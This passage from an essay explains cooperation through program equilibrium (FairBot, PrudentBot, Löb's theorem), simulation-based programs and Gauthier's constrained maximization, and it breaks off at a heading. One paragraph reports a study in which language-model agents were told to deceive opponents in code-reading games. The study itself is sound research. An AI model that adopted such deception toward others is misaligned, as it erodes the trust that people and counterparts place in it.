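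Models also overestimate their similarity to one another. Five models agreed so rarely on a set of very hard academic questions that similarity scores based on their answers led to almost constant defection, with an average payoff of 1.02. When the models judged the similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores and earned 1.62 on average. They did better because they all overestimated their similarity. An opponent that could fake a high score might get the same cooperation and then defect, so an agent has reason to want better evidence than a score, such as the other player's code.

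## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

If another player is a computer program, its source code is a much better guide to what it will do than a similarity score. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs, which makes it a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs.

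Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when the players submit programs that can read each other's code, though it never is in the ordinary version. Tennenholtz shows this with a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $1,000,000. A player who switched to any other program would face a defector and get at most $1,000.

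This program, which later writers call CliqueBot, is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the same instructions in another language, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to work out in advance which to include.

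### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which responds to what the other program does rather than how it is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs and proofs encoded as numbers. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

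Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is hard to foresee, because each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems circular. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

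Löb's theorem states that if a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true," it can also prove P. A reliable system therefore cannot prove such a statement for every P, perhaps surprisingly, since the statement only means that a proof of P in the system can be trusted. For example, if the system could prove "if '0 = 1' is provable in this system, then 0 = 1," it could also prove that 0 = 1.

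To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. If A is provable, FairBot 2 will find a proof and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 2, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
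4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B."
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The argument never assumes that the two programs have the same text, so FairBots by different authors can cooperate.

The outcome does depend on what each program needs to prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though each seems friendlier than FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the argument above turns it into a proof that both defect.

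Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this friendlier program meets one that, like FairBot, requires a proof of cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) answers the question with the same swap, which turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. The program that requires a proof never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the friendlier program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues verified the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

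### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it easily finds a proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. Barasz and colleagues think FairBot should defect in the first case too, since it would receive another $1,000.

They therefore describe a stricter program, PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a constant defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and itself. The table shows what each program gets with the twins' payoffs.

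| Program | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Constant defector** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **FairBot** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **PrudentBot** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

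PrudentBot assumes, as an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because it needs this to check how the other program treats a constant defector. FairBot, for example, defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this search will fail. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if Peano arithmetic proved that it had no proof of some statement, it would prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot do that.

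Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of someone with a cold, who can stay at home or go out and spread the virus. The virus could mutate and put her in the hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should infect her friends in return for its cooperation. FDT also recommends defecting against a machine that always cooperates.

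No program, including PrudentBot, could be the best against every opponent, because for any given program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

### Proofs of limited length

Because a real program cannot search forever, Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two of these programs cooperate if k is large enough. The same holds for two differently written programs if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if its limit on proof length increases with the length of the other's code.

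If k, the limit on proof length, is too small, a program can fail to prove obvious facts. Critch and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates unless it can prove, in ten characters or fewer, that the other program will defect. It cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is longer than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find the proof and defect.

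*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how large k must be for two FairBots to cooperate. Trying every possible proof would be infeasible, because an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of just 50 characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore work out mathematically what their programs would do, without running them.

### Running the other program

A program could instead simulate the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this problem with a program that cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result.

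Suppose both players submit this program with ε set to 1%. Each run has a 1% chance of cooperating without starting another, so the chain ends after 99 simulations on average. The last simulation cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it started, so both programs always cooperate in the real game.

A constant defector can exploit this program slightly, because the program cooperates outright 1% of the time. The defector's average payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. This is far less than the $1,000,000 its author would have received by submitting Oesterheld's program, so mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium.

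*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) likens these nested simulations to the rounds of a repeated game. Simulation-based programs are less fragile than CliqueBot because they respond identically to any two programs that behave alike. But Oesterheld's program does not work well with more than two players. With three, each run would have to simulate two opponents, so the number of simulations would nearly double at every level and the process might never end.

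It is unclear whether simulation or proof search is more practical. Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation, while Critch and colleagues think a well-designed proof search could be faster.

### How much the programs must see

Reading code helps only if it reveals what the other program will do. Suppose each player could replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the game then has the same equilibrium outcomes as one without any code, provided players choose their programs without randomizing. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection.

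However, partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation. In one experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave programs imperfect signals about which of eight programs they faced. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced one it would normally cooperate with. In one version, the programs required 80% confidence and the signals reflected how programs behave. When the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty had to identify their opponent exactly to cooperate.

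A similar threshold appears in systems that learn, such as neural networks, whose behavior depends on numerical parameters. In a model from Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, each player has one number, and raising it makes that player more likely to cooperate. It also makes the other player more likely to cooperate, with an effect γ times as strong. Each player keeps adjusting its own number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. If both start out cooperating about half the time, they move toward cooperation when:

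γ > (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

With the twins' payoffs, the threshold for γ is 0.001. A player who becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate gives up $10 on average. If γ is 0.001, the other player then becomes 0.001 percentage points more likely to cooperate, which is worth $10 to the first. FDT has the same threshold for the probability that two players run the same function, but here the link is causal, because each player's behavior responds to the other's number. When Todorov and colleagues trained networks that started without this sensitivity, the networks did not reliably learn it.

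### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write programs of this kind. Models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

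In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten-round games and revised them nine times, after seeing their opponent's previous code. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents. The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the honest or the deceptive type. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximize their payoffs took over.

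This is weak evidence about one-round games, because programs that play ten rounds can reward and punish each other for earlier moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon dropped the code that analyzed their opponents' programs and relied on simple reciprocity.

### Why causal agents can cooperate this way

Critch thinks FairBot poses a challenge for CDT. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. Neither printout affects the other, so causal reasoning implies that each program would do better to print "defect." But a program that printed "defect" would not be FairBot, and the other program would have read its code and defected too.

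*Program equilibrium* does not require rejecting CDT, as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out. An agent's choice of program causally affects the other program's move, because the other program reads it, so she doesn't need to believe that she controls the past or anything else she cannot cause. If she expects the other player to submit FairBot, CDT values submitting FairBot at $1,000,000 and submitting a constant defector at $1,000, so she submits FairBot, much as she would sign a contract. If she is wrong and the other player submits a constant defector, FairBot still earns her the same $1,000 that a constant defector would.

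But she can do this only if she and the other player can exchange code before they act and trust that each will run the code they shared. Agents too far apart to exchange anything still need an acausal reason to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues do not think their results show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice, partly because a perfectly reliable exchange of code is so artificial.

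### Fair and unfair equilibria

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when programs can read each other's code. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching alone. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs and found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with none, and one in which players choose programs at random and both cooperate about 61% of the time. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended up cooperating fully, though with a larger set of ten programs, only 97.5% of populations did.

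Equilibria can also be very unequal. Tennenholtz proves that players can reach any payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to hold its payoff down. In the twins' game, this minimum is $1,000. Suppose Ann and Ben submit the same program, which defects if the two texts differ. If they match, it makes Ben cooperate every time but Ann only 1% of the time. Their average payoffs are:

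- Ben: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000.
- Ann: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,990.

If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program will defect and he will get at most $1,000, so he is better off accepting. Compared with full cooperation, he gives up $990,000 so that Ann can gain $990.

The same deal with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, and so is full cooperation. If Ann and Ben each submit a program that demands the better role, the texts differ and both get $1,000. Each may therefore hurry to commit first, as in a commitment race. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot do not resolve such conflicts in other games. The programs can enforce a deal, but the players still need a way to choose one, such as a shared principle for dividing the gains fairly.

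## Gauthier's argument that rational agents will accept moral constraints

David Gauthier proposes a principle for dividing the gains from cooperation. He argues that rational agents would agree to it and keep their agreement without courts, punishments or access to each other's code. In his view, the constraints they would accept are the part of morality that reason supports.

Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986) begins with agents who may have any goals. They may be completely indifferent to one another, and Gauthier never claims that they ought to care. He doesn't think people are like this, but he wants an argument for morality that would work even if they were.

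Gauthier's opponent is the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign with the power to punish. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) describes Gauthier as looking for a moral answer instead of a political one. He wants to show that agents would keep their agreements even when nobody could force them to.

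### Dividing the gains

Carlsmith explains Gauthier's principle with a lopsided prisoner's dilemma. Clara and Dan each press one of two buttons, and both care only about their own happiness. "Take" gives whoever presses it one happy day. Clara's "give" button gives Dan two happy days, and Dan's gives Clara three.

| | Dan gives | Dan takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Clara gives** | Clara 3, Dan 2 | Clara 0, Dan 3 |
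| **Clara takes** | Clara 4, Dan 0 | Clara 1, Dan 1 |

Taking dominates giving, so without an agreement Dan and Clara get one day each. Both would do better if they always gave, but Dan might complain that he would gain one day while Clara gained two. They could also agree that one of them will give only some of the time.

Gauthier compares what each player gains with the most that player could hope to gain:

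1. Neither will accept less than the one day they get without an agreement.
2. Clara does best if Dan always gives and she gives half the time. She then gets 3.5 days and Dan gets 1, so the most she can gain is 2.5 days.
3. Dan does best if Clara always gives and he gives a third of the time. He then gets 8/3 days and Clara gets 1, so the most he can gain is 5/3 days.
4. A player's relative concession is the share of this maximum that the player gives up. The players should choose the agreement whose largest relative concession is as small as possible.

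Gauthier calls this rule minimax relative concession. Under it, Clara and Dan each give up a third of their maximum gain. Clara gains 5/3 days and ends up with 8/3, while Dan gains 10/9 and ends up with 19/9. They can achieve this if Clara always gives and Dan gives 8/9 of the time. If both always gave, Clara would concede only 20% of her maximum gain and Dan 40% of his.

Other bargaining rules lead to different agreements. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains. Under his rule both players would give every time, since the product is then 2 × 1 = 2, compared with 5/3 × 10/9, or about 1.85, under Gauthier's rule. If morality is whatever rational agents would agree to, its content depends on which bargaining rule is the rational one.

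### Keeping the agreement

When Clara and Dan return to their buttons, taking still dominates. Gauthier calls an agent that would now break the agreement a straightforward maximizer, because it always chooses the act that best serves its goals. A constrained maximizer keeps fair bargains with others like itself even when breaking them would serve its goals better.

A constrained maximizer acts on a joint plan only if it would be beneficial and roughly fair if everyone followed it, and if she expects to do better by following it than she would if everyone acted separately. So if Clara knows that Dan will take, she takes too. Gauthier also would not count her as constrained if she cooperated only to protect her reputation.

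Uzan-Milofsky explains that Gauthier also wants these agents to hold out for fair terms. Suppose Dan offers to give only 40% of the time if Clara always gives. She would get 1.2 days instead of 1, while Dan would get 2.6. Others would soon learn to exploit an agent who accepts any improvement, so Gauthier thinks a rational agent would refuse the offer.

His simplest argument for becoming a constrained maximizer assumes that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. With the payoffs in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a straightforward maximizer gets $1,000 from every meeting, because nobody cooperates with it. If a share r of the population are constrained maximizers, each expects r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000. This is more than $1,000 whenever r is above zero, so an agent who wants money should become a constrained maximizer.

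### How well agents must read each other

Parfit objected that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Gauthier replied that people are "translucent": others can judge their dispositions better than chance, though not with certainty. *Morals by agreement* includes a calculation of how translucent they must be, which *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out. It relies on three quantities:

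- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one of her own kind, while he sees what she is and exploits her.

In every other meeting, both players defect and get P, the payoff for mutual defection. With T, R and S again standing for the payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation and cooperating alone, the expected payoffs are:

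- Constrained maximizer: P + r × p × (R − P) − (1 − r) × q × (P − S).
- Straightforward maximizer: P + r × q × (T − P).

The constrained maximizer does better when her gains from cooperation exceed the sum of what she loses to exploiters and what she could have gained by exploiting others. Subtracting P from both payoffs and dividing by r × q × (R − P) gives the condition:

p/q > [(T − P) + ((1 − r)/r) × (P − S)] / (R − P)

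The table shows the ratio that p/q must exceed for the twins' payoffs and for a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Share of constrained maximizers | Payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 | Twins' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.001 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.002 |
| 10% | 11 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 101 | 1.1 |

In the game with smaller stakes, suppose half the population is constrained, and constrained maximizers recognize each other 80% of the time and are exploited by straightforward maximizers 20% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 4, which is high enough for constrained maximizers to do better, averaging 1.3 compared with 1.2 for straightforward maximizers. If the rate of exploitation were 30%, constrained maximizers would average 1.25 and straightforward maximizers 1.3. With the twins' payoffs, constrained maximizers need to recognize each other only slightly more often than they are exploited, because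 cooperation is worth so much more than anything else at stake.

Whether real people meet the condition is an empirical question, and Uzan-Milofsky thinks Gauthier explains too little in his book about how people detect each other's dispositions. Gauthier expects constrained maximizers to work at detecting cheats, but cheats have just as much reason to work at disguising themselves. Constrained maximizers must also be able to exclude the cheats they detect, which may be expensive or impossible when the benefit is something like a road or a lighthouse.

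Parfit says in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier later dropped the claim that people cannot deceive one another. Gauthier argued instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have broken. Parfit asks what those benefits could be if an insincere promise would have worked equally well. Peace of mind might be one, but an agent with arbitrary goals need not value it.

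### When everyone is choosing a disposition

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but finds a deeper problem. The argument works for one agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers, but it doesn't show what a group of rational agents would do if they were all choosing their dispositions. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, similarly objects that Gauthier requires agents in a prisoner's dilemma to consider that others are choosing too, yet lets them treat everyone else's disposition as fixed when they choose their own.

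The calculation also implies that the first constrained maximizer in a society would have nobody to cooperate with, so she would gain nothing from the disposition and would lose whenever a cheat fooled her. Gauthier's argument therefore better explains why agents would keep the disposition where it is already common than why a society of Fooles would adopt it.

Even two constrained maximizers who can see each other's dispositions perfectly may fail to cooperate. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, but Mintoff points out that this gives neither of them a reason to expect it. They could both cooperate or both defect without breaking the rule. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would settle the matter, but that definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggests an independent test, which is to cooperate with anyone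 who would return cooperation when moving second. FairBot avoids a similar circularity using Löb's theorem, but only because it can search for proofs about the other program's code.

The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs to see how such dispositions would fare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, one approximates constrained maximization, cooperating with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators. Another, which Danielson calls reciprocal cooperation, does just as well with copies of itself and with constrained maximizers, but it defects against unconditional cooperators and so gains more from them. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, because if an agent should adopt whichever disposition benefits it most, it should exploit unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does.

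### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Suppose nevertheless that constrained maximization is the best disposition to have. Gauthier concludes that the acts it leads to are also rational. On this view, Clara is rational to give even if she has already seen Dan give, though she would get an extra day by taking. The updateless theories also imply that she is rational to give, just as they imply that the traveler is rational to pay her driver after reaching the city.

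Carlsmith uses an example to test whether it is rational to act on a disposition whenever it was rational to acquire it. An eccentric offers someone ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose her, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of her hair whenever anyone shouts "Eureka!" She presses it, takes the money and goes home, where her roommate shouts the word. It was rational to acquire the disposition, but it hardly seems rational to tear out her hair.

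UDT would presumably agree. The eccentric paid her for pressing the button, whatever she did afterward, so the best policy is to press it and then resist if she can. The driver, by contrast, gives the traveler a ride because he foresees that she will pay. Updateless theories therefore support some of Gauthier's conclusions without relying on his general principle that a rational disposition makes the resulting acts rational.

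Parfit's main counterexample involves two people on a desert island who can read each other perfectly. One has a bomb and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set it off. The victim can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he manages to do so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the victim hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the victim to refuse and die.

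Gauthier once accepted this result but later revised his principle so that agents need not keep a disposition that has turned out to make their lives worse. Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring threats had saved the victim's life some years before. Acquiring the disposition was therefore still good for him on the whole, so under the revised principle he should still die for the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

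To avoid this, Gauthier could say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for the agent. It would then be rational for the victim to hand over the coconut, but this would also support the Foole's view that it can be rational to break a promise. Being trustworthy helps someone while she is negotiating. Once the other side has done its part, she would be better off without the disposition if she could break her word quickly and secretly.

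Gauthier's best reply comes from a debate with Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to actually do so. Gauthier denied "that actions necessary to a rational policy may themselves be irrational". He argued that someone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires.

Parfit answers that the policy's success requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. He illustrates this with a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While insane, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that these acts are rational because they convince the robber. But if the robber saw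 the man take the drug and already knows what it does, the acts achieve nothing, yet Gauthier's principle still implies that they are rational.

This answer is convincing where the drug or the button produces the benefit by itself. It is weaker where other people respond to an accurate forecast of the act, because the agent then cannot easily get the benefit without performing the act. The traveler, for example, can't count on a ride if she is going to keep her money. Ordinary promises fall in between, because a person can look trustworthy when she sincerely means to keep her word and then change her mind later.

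Gauthier also argued that people would be better off if they believed his theory of rationality instead of the standard one. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends. A belief can be useful without being true. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that only men named Bertie in pink bow ties could act rationally.

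### Is the agent still constrained?

It is not obvious what a disposition to keep agreements consists of. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, considers two possibilities and finds that each conflicts with something Gauthier says.

One possibility is that the disposition works like a habit or a hypnotic compulsion, making Clara give when she would rather take. But Gauthier defines a rational act as one that best satisfies the agent's present preferences. By that standard, it was sensible for Clara to acquire the disposition, but it is irrational for her to act on it, and she would drop it if she could as soon as Dan had given. Making the disposition permanent would reassure Dan, but it wouldn't make it rational for her to give.

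Clara may instead acquire a new preference for cooperating with people who share it, strong enough to outweigh her desire for an extra happy day. Giving is then rational and voluntary, but nothing constrains her, since she is doing what she most wants. On this reading, which MacIntosh favors, Clara resembles Schwarz's prisoner, who stays silent because she minds her clone's sentence as much as her own. The Foole could admit that he would be wise to acquire such a preference and still say that agents should do whatever best serves the preferences they have.

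Gauthier eventually changed his theory of rationality. In a 2013 article, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* summarizes, he describes the parties as rational cooperators rather than as maximizers who accept a constraint. They look for outcomes where nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, and among these they choose the one that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. Clara and Dan would reach the same agreement as before, because a gain of two thirds of the maximum is a concession of one third. But the new theory gives up much of the original ambition, because the Foole, who accepted that rational agents maximize utility, has no evident reason to accept that they are cooperators.

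### A bargain nobody made

Clara and Dan negotiated in person, but the moral rules in Gauthier's theory come from a bargain that people would have made in a hypothetical negotiation. UDT also appeals to standpoints that nobody has occupied, and faces the problem of choosing a prior. But it selects the policy that would best serve the agent's own goals, whereas Gauthier asks her to follow terms that everyone would have accepted in the hypothetical negotiation.

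The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. According to *Contractarianism*, Gauthier and others reply that they use the contract as a thought experiment to discover what rationality requires, not as a binding promise.

This makes it important to explain why agents should care about one imaginary bargain and not another. Suppose the eccentric never offered anyone ten million dollars. Most people would still have accepted such an offer, and so would have become disposed to tear out their hair. That gives nobody a reason to tear out their hair now. If an agent had reason to keep every agreement she would have made, she would have reason to do almost anything.

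Gauthier answers that following the rules of his imagined bargain brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith finds this appealing but doubts that it could persuade the agents Gauthier began with. They may not want to live in a voluntary association, and even those who do may value it less than what they could gain by cheating. They do have a reason to follow the imagined bargain if others will recognize and reward those who do, since this saves them from having to negotiate. But they would have the same reason to follow any other terms that people happened to expect.

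### Threats and the Lockean proviso

The agreement people would reach also depends on what would happen without one. Suppose a strong man and a weaker man share an island, and the weaker man can grow five units of food. The strong man beats him until he hands over the crop. If the beatings are as bad for the weaker man as losing four units of food, and the effort is as bad for the strong man as losing one, the weaker man ends up with −4 and the strong man with 4.

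Both would be better off if the weaker man surrendered most of his food without a fight. Compared with the beatings, the strong man can gain at most one unit, by getting the whole crop without effort. The weaker man can gain at most five, by keeping one unit and avoiding the beatings. Under minimax relative concession, each man gets five sixths of his own maximum gain, so the strong man gets about 4.83 units of food and the weaker man keeps 0.17.

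Few people would call this a moral agreement. The political philosopher John Rawls described the principle behind it as "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier rules out such outcomes by restricting the position from which people bargain. His Lockean proviso, adapted from Nozick and ultimately from John Locke's theory of property, forbids making others worse off except where necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. An agent makes someone worse off if that person would have done better in the agent's absence.

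Without the strong man, the weaker one would have kept his crop and avoided the beatings. The bargain must therefore start with the weaker man holding all five units, and the strong man has no claim on them. Uzan-Milofsky explains that, more generally, the proviso gives people exclusive use of their own bodies and abilities, and compensation if others take what they produce.

Gauthier imagines sixteen Robinson Crusoes on separate islands, one for each combination of strong or weak, clever or stupid, energetic or lazy, and well or poorly supplied. He thinks the luckier ones owe nothing to the others, and that bargaining should start from what each could achieve alone, even though this makes their starting positions unequal.

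Gauthier needs to explain why the strong man would accept the proviso. One argument is that coerced agreements are unstable, because the victim has no reason to keep the agreement once the beatings stop. A constrained maximizer in the victim's place would refuse to hand over the food until he was offered fairer terms. But the strong man could equally refuse to stop the beatings except on his own terms. Each would do better if he could commit first, and nothing in the theory so far gives the victim's commitment priority.

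Gauthier has two further arguments about threats that would hurt both sides. First, he says that rational agents would not carry out such threats if negotiations failed, so the threats should not affect the bargain. Carlsmith finds this strange, since Gauthier elsewhere allows agents to acquire dispositions to do things that are against their interests. Second, Gauthier argues that both sides would do better if neither made threats, so they would both agree in advance to give them up. This is more persuasive, but it doesn't apply to the island example, where the beatings leave the strong man four units better off than if he had left his neighbor alone.

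The proviso may also permit things it seems designed to forbid. Suppose the island also grows wild fruit, and the weaker man's arrival cut the harvest from twenty units to ten. The strong man is now worse off than he would have been alone. Forcing the newcomer to work for him would help make up the loss, and it is unclear whether the proviso rules this out.

Uzan-Milofsky concludes that Gauthier puts moral standards into his theory instead of deriving them from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a general difficulty for theories of this kind. An agreement reached from an unrestricted starting point may only reflect who can hurt whom, but if moral rules restrict the starting point, those rules do not come from the agreement. Some philosophers respond that rationality itself requires a fair starting point, but others deny that agents with arbitrary goals would have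 to accept this.

Even if every rational agent accepted the proviso, it would apply only between people who intend to cooperate. Under Gauthier's theory, a strong agent has no reason to extend it to someone who has nothing to offer.

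## Ethics from correlated choice: the Golden Rule and distant strangers

Gauthier's agents cooperate only with people who might cooperate in return. Gary Drescher argues that an agent can also have a selfish reason to help someone who will never be able to help her. If her choice settles what similar people choose, and some of them can help her, it is in her interest to treat others as she would like them to treat her.

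Drescher, in *Good and Real*, tries to reconcile a purely mechanical universe with consciousness, choice and ethics. His argument for helping others, which he also gave in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent chooses by working out what would be the case if she took each option, and then takes the option with the best result.
2. What would be the case can include facts that she does not cause, such as the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem.
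3. Other people's choices can be among these facts. If she refused to help a stranger at a small cost to herself, people who reason as she does would refuse in similar situations, including those in which she needs the help.

So she has a reason to help even when the effects of helping, taken alone, leave her worse off. Drescher says this begins to sound like the Golden Rule.

### Helping people who cannot help back

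In real life, two people rarely face the same choice about each other. Drescher thinks his argument still holds, because the person an agent helps need not be the person who helps her.

His prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays $99 each and mutual defection $1, can be restated as a choice between keeping $1 and giving it up so that the other player gets $99. Suppose Ruth can give only to Sam, Sam only to Tess, and Tess only to Ruth. Let d be the probability that Tess gives if Ruth gives, minus the probability that Tess gives if Ruth keeps her dollar. Giving costs Ruth $1 and raises the amount she can expect from Tess by 99 × d dollars, so she should give if d is above 1/99, or about 1%. Her decision therefore depends on how strongly her choice is correlated with that of Tess, whom she cannot help, and not on whether Sam would ever help anyone.

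Drescher goes further and holds that Ruth should give even if she already knows that Tess has given. He compares this to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. UDT can support his view in both cases, but EDT cannot.

The difference between the theories is larger when the chain has an end. Suppose ten people stand in a line, and each can give only to the person behind her. Nobody can give to the woman at the front, so under EDT she keeps her dollar. The second person can foresee this and keeps his too, and so on down the line, so all ten end up with $1. But suppose they don't know their places and are certain to choose alike. If they give, each has a 90% chance of standing behind someone who gives, so giving is worth $89.10 on average, compared with $1 for keeping. A follower of UDT who judges policies as if she didn't yet know her place gives even after she learns she is at the front.

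### A missing theory and too much "ought"

The argument depends on what "would be" the case if someone chose differently, and Drescher admits in the talk that he has no convincing theory of this relation. He mentions the formal accounts by Lewis and Pearl but doubts that they are right for making choices. Instead, he offers test cases that a good theory should get right, so that agents don't end up regretting their own rationality.

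A 2009 review of Drescher's *Good and Real* on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts the book's conclusions but not its reasoning. Drescher's relation is supposed to be stronger than correlation and weaker than causation. The reviewer finds that it behaves much like causation, and sees no reason to give it more weight than a correlation unless it is causation. Drescher later came to regard the book's decision theory as inadequate and UDT as more promising.

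Yudkowsky admires Drescher's book and shares most of its views about Newcomb's problem, but he thinks Drescher tries to derive far too much "ought" from decision theory, even treating it as the source of morality. Oesterheld illustrates the mistake with an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain, where people punished anyone who was not a good Catholic. She would have selfish reasons to act exactly like a devout Catholic, but she would not have derived Catholic morality from the facts. She would only have worked out how to serve a goal she already had. The same is true of an agent who helps strangers because of what her choice implies about others' choices.

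### What if everyone did that?

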